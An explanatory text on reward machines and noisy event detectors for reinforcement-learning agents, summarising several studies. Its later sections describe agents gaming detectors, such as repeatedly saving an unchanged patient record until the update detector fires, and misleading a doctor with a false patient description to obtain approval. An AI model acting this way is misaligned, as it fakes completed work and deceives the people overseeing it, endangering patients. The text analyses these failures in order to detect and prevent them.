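When an event is rare, even an accurate sensor can also produce many false detections. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving through an office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not the cell has coffee. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, 10,800 readings include about 198 correct detections and 106 false alarms, so a detection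 is right only about 65% of the time. Before trusting a detector, the designer needs to know how often its detections are right, as well as its overall accuracy.

### Acting on uncertain propositions

An agent that knows its detectors are unreliable can keep a probability for each automaton state instead of assuming a single one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three ways to estimate the automaton state:

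- "Naive" takes the detector's best guess at every step and moves the automaton accordingly.
- "Independent belief updating" keeps a probability for each automaton state and treats every reading as new evidence.
- "Temporal dependency modelling" estimates these probabilities from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings of the same thing add no information.

The agents received the true rewards during training but had to act without the true labels. In one task, a robot digs for gold and takes it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. In another, the agent drives past a traffic light to fetch a package. It can also drive in reverse, but then it does not see the light. In the third, the agent has to make sure three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house.

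| Method | Gold | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | digs up pyrite in a nearby cell and goes straight to the depot | reverses through the junction, even on red | does the chores |
| Independent belief updating | digs in the same cells again and again | waits for green | stays outside the kitchen |
| Temporal dependency modelling | digs in several different cells | waits for green | does the chores |

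The naive driver runs red lights because the light is red less than half the time, so its best guess is always that it has done nothing wrong.

Independent updating fails because it counts the same evidence repeatedly. If a cell contains gold with probability 0.3, digging there twice should leave the estimate at 0.3, but this method raises it to 0.51, and to 1 − 0.7^k after k attempts. In the kitchen task, each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3. After ten steps outside the door, the estimate for each chore is 1 − (2/3)^10, or about 98%, although the agent has learned nothing about the kitchen.

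Temporal dependency modelling learned about as quickly and performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels, both in these tasks and in a fourth with a simulated robot car. Li and colleagues averaged their learning curves over eight runs. A standard recurrent network, which has a memory but no automaton, made little progress. However, outside the gold task, the method needs training data labelled with the true automaton states. Li and colleagues used 2,000 episodes per task, and changing the procedure would require new labels. The estimates may also be poor for transitions that rarely occur in the data, as Li and colleagues warn, and in a procedure these may be the violations the designer cares about most.

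Parac and colleagues do not need true labels, but they assume that the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success, in failure or without a result. Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the reward machine. It samples several possible readings of each noisy trace and searches for a simple machine that explains most of them. The agent uses independent belief updating.

The experiments covered three tasks in the office grid and three with moving coloured balls. In the main tests, only the detectors for the first required event were noisy, and their detections were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. A detector's overall accuracy can be much higher than these percentages. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a detector whose detections are right 80% of the time must be about 99.5% accurate overall.

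Prob-IRM solved all six tasks with few exceptions and usually performed about as well as an agent with a correct hand-written machine. The main exception was a task with four locations in a fixed order, where one difficult set of maps lowered the results at 80%. An older method that ignores noise solved five of the six tasks with perfect detectors but did much worse with noisy ones.

Longer procedures remain a problem. At 80% detection accuracy, the agents did well with sequences of up to three locations, started to fail at four and failed badly at five. If each required detection is right with probability 0.8, all five are right only 33% of the time, so few of the successful traces contain the correct sequence.

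Another result, about thresholds, is useful even to a designer who writes the machine by hand. A proposition counts as true when its probability is high enough to meet the threshold. When detections were right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but one of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing.

A correct machine can be a poor choice when several detectors are noisy. The hand-written machine for fetching coffee had a direct transition from start to success, for the case where coffee and office are detected at the same step. When all detectors were noisy, each step added a little to the estimated probability of success, and episodes could end before the robot had done anything. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly and did better.

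### Learning the detectors

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the detectors and the automaton together. A neural network turns each observation into probabilities for a fixed number of symbols, and a table of adjustable numbers represents the automaton's transitions. Another table maps the automaton state to a predicted reward. Training adjusts all three until the predicted rewards match those the agent received.

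The tests used a small world with several items that the agent had to visit or avoid. The agent observed either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 pixel image. The method used five symbols and either five or 30 automaton states. Over five runs per task, it generally earned more reward than recurrent networks. The advantage was largest when the agent had to avoid certain items, probably because each mistake brought an immediate penalty. Dewidar and Umili gave the method the true number of symbols, which they acknowledge is unrealistic in many applications.

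A more basic limitation for enforcing a procedure is that this method needs rewards that already reflect whether the agent followed it, so someone still has to judge the runs. Its symbols also have no names. Swapping two symbols throughout the network and the transition table leaves every prediction unchanged, so nothing in training makes "symbol 3" mean "the agent updates the record".

A learned automaton can also omit a required step. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office that the agent can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Every trace that reaches the office therefore includes coffee, so the simplest automaton that fits the data requires only the office. If someone later opens another door to the office, the agent can satisfy this automaton without fetching coffee. The designer can catch such omissions by running the inclusion check on the learned automaton and the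 intended one.

### Making the detector fire

Random detector errors make rewards less reliable, but an agent can also learn to cause errors that increase its reward. The reward depends on the detector's output, so training reinforces any behaviour that makes the detector fire, whether or not the agent carries out the step.

Suppose a real update of a patient's record takes five steps, while opening the record and saving it unchanged takes one step and triggers the update detector 30% of the time. If the formula allows other steps between the events it requires, the agent can keep saving the unchanged record until the detector triggers, which takes 3.3 steps on average. Faking the update is then faster on average than making it, as it would be for any trigger rate above 20%.

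The designer may not be able to tell from the detector's average error rate how often it will be wrong when the trained agent runs. A detector with a 1% error rate might make mistakes at random steps, or it might be wrong in the same 1% of situations every time. Both get the same score on a test set of ordinary behaviour. But in the second case, an agent that finds one of these situations can return to it in every run, and the detector may then be wrong in nearly every run.

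Under the method of Parac and colleagues, waiting can also increase the agent's reward, because the reward depends on the agent's estimate of the automaton state. In one of their examples, a robot stays in a cell where the coffee sensor fires. The estimated probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 after one reading to 0.96 after three, although all the readings come from the same cell. If the office detector is perfect and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot receives about 0.65 for going to the office at once and 0.94 for waiting two more steps first. These rewards are the same whether or not the cell contains coffee. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate but report that it had minimal practical impact in their experiments.

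To find such behaviour, the designer has to test the detector again on traces from the trained agent, using evidence that was not part of the reward. For the patient record, a program could compare the database before and after each supposed update. Someone could also review a random sample of the runs that the detector counted as correct. If 3% of these runs are fakes, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Adding the new check to the reward prevents these fakes from being rewarded, but the agent may learn to fool that check too, so the designer should keep some checks for testing only.

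### Following every step and defeating the purpose

Even when every detector is correct, an agent can satisfy the specification without following the intended procedure, because two runs with the same labels always get the same verdict. For example, an agent can send the doctor a misleading description of the patient, wait for the reply, and change the dose after the doctor approves. The specification passes its checks and the satisfaction probability is 100%, even though the doctor never had a chance to judge the real case.

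The designer can add a proposition such as "the request describes the patient accurately", which rules out the misleading request if a detector can reliably tell whether the proposition is true. But an accurate request can still leave out the one fact that matters or reach the doctor when nobody has time to read it. Each new proposition covers a case someone has thought of. The procedure is meant to ensure that a competent person considers the change before it happens, and that purpose is hard to reduce to a list of such cases.

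Procedures are still useful even though an agent can follow one while defeating its purpose. Measures of outcomes have the same weakness, since an agent can improve the recorded blood pressure without helping the patient. A procedure at least makes some ways of defeating its purpose harder. If an agent must ask for approval before changing a dose, it has to mislead a person who may notice and refuse. Someone can also compare the written request with the patient's condition later. Many failures involve no deception, and the procedure and its tests can catch these, such as when an agent skips the request to save time.

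The opposing argument is that an agent also fails if it exactly follows a bad procedure. Suppose a patient has a severe reaction to the current dose while the doctor is asleep. The agent requests approval and waits, as the formula requires, and the patient gets worse. Better training makes the agent more likely to wait, and an action mask leaves it no alternative. The designer can add a branch for an emergency only if someone has anticipated it.

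Designers therefore need to measure results as well as compliance. The most informative runs are those where one is good and the other is bad. If the patient was harmed even though the agent followed the procedure, the procedure may be at fault. When the agent broke a rule and the patient did well, the designer should find out whether the rule was wrong or the agent was lucky.
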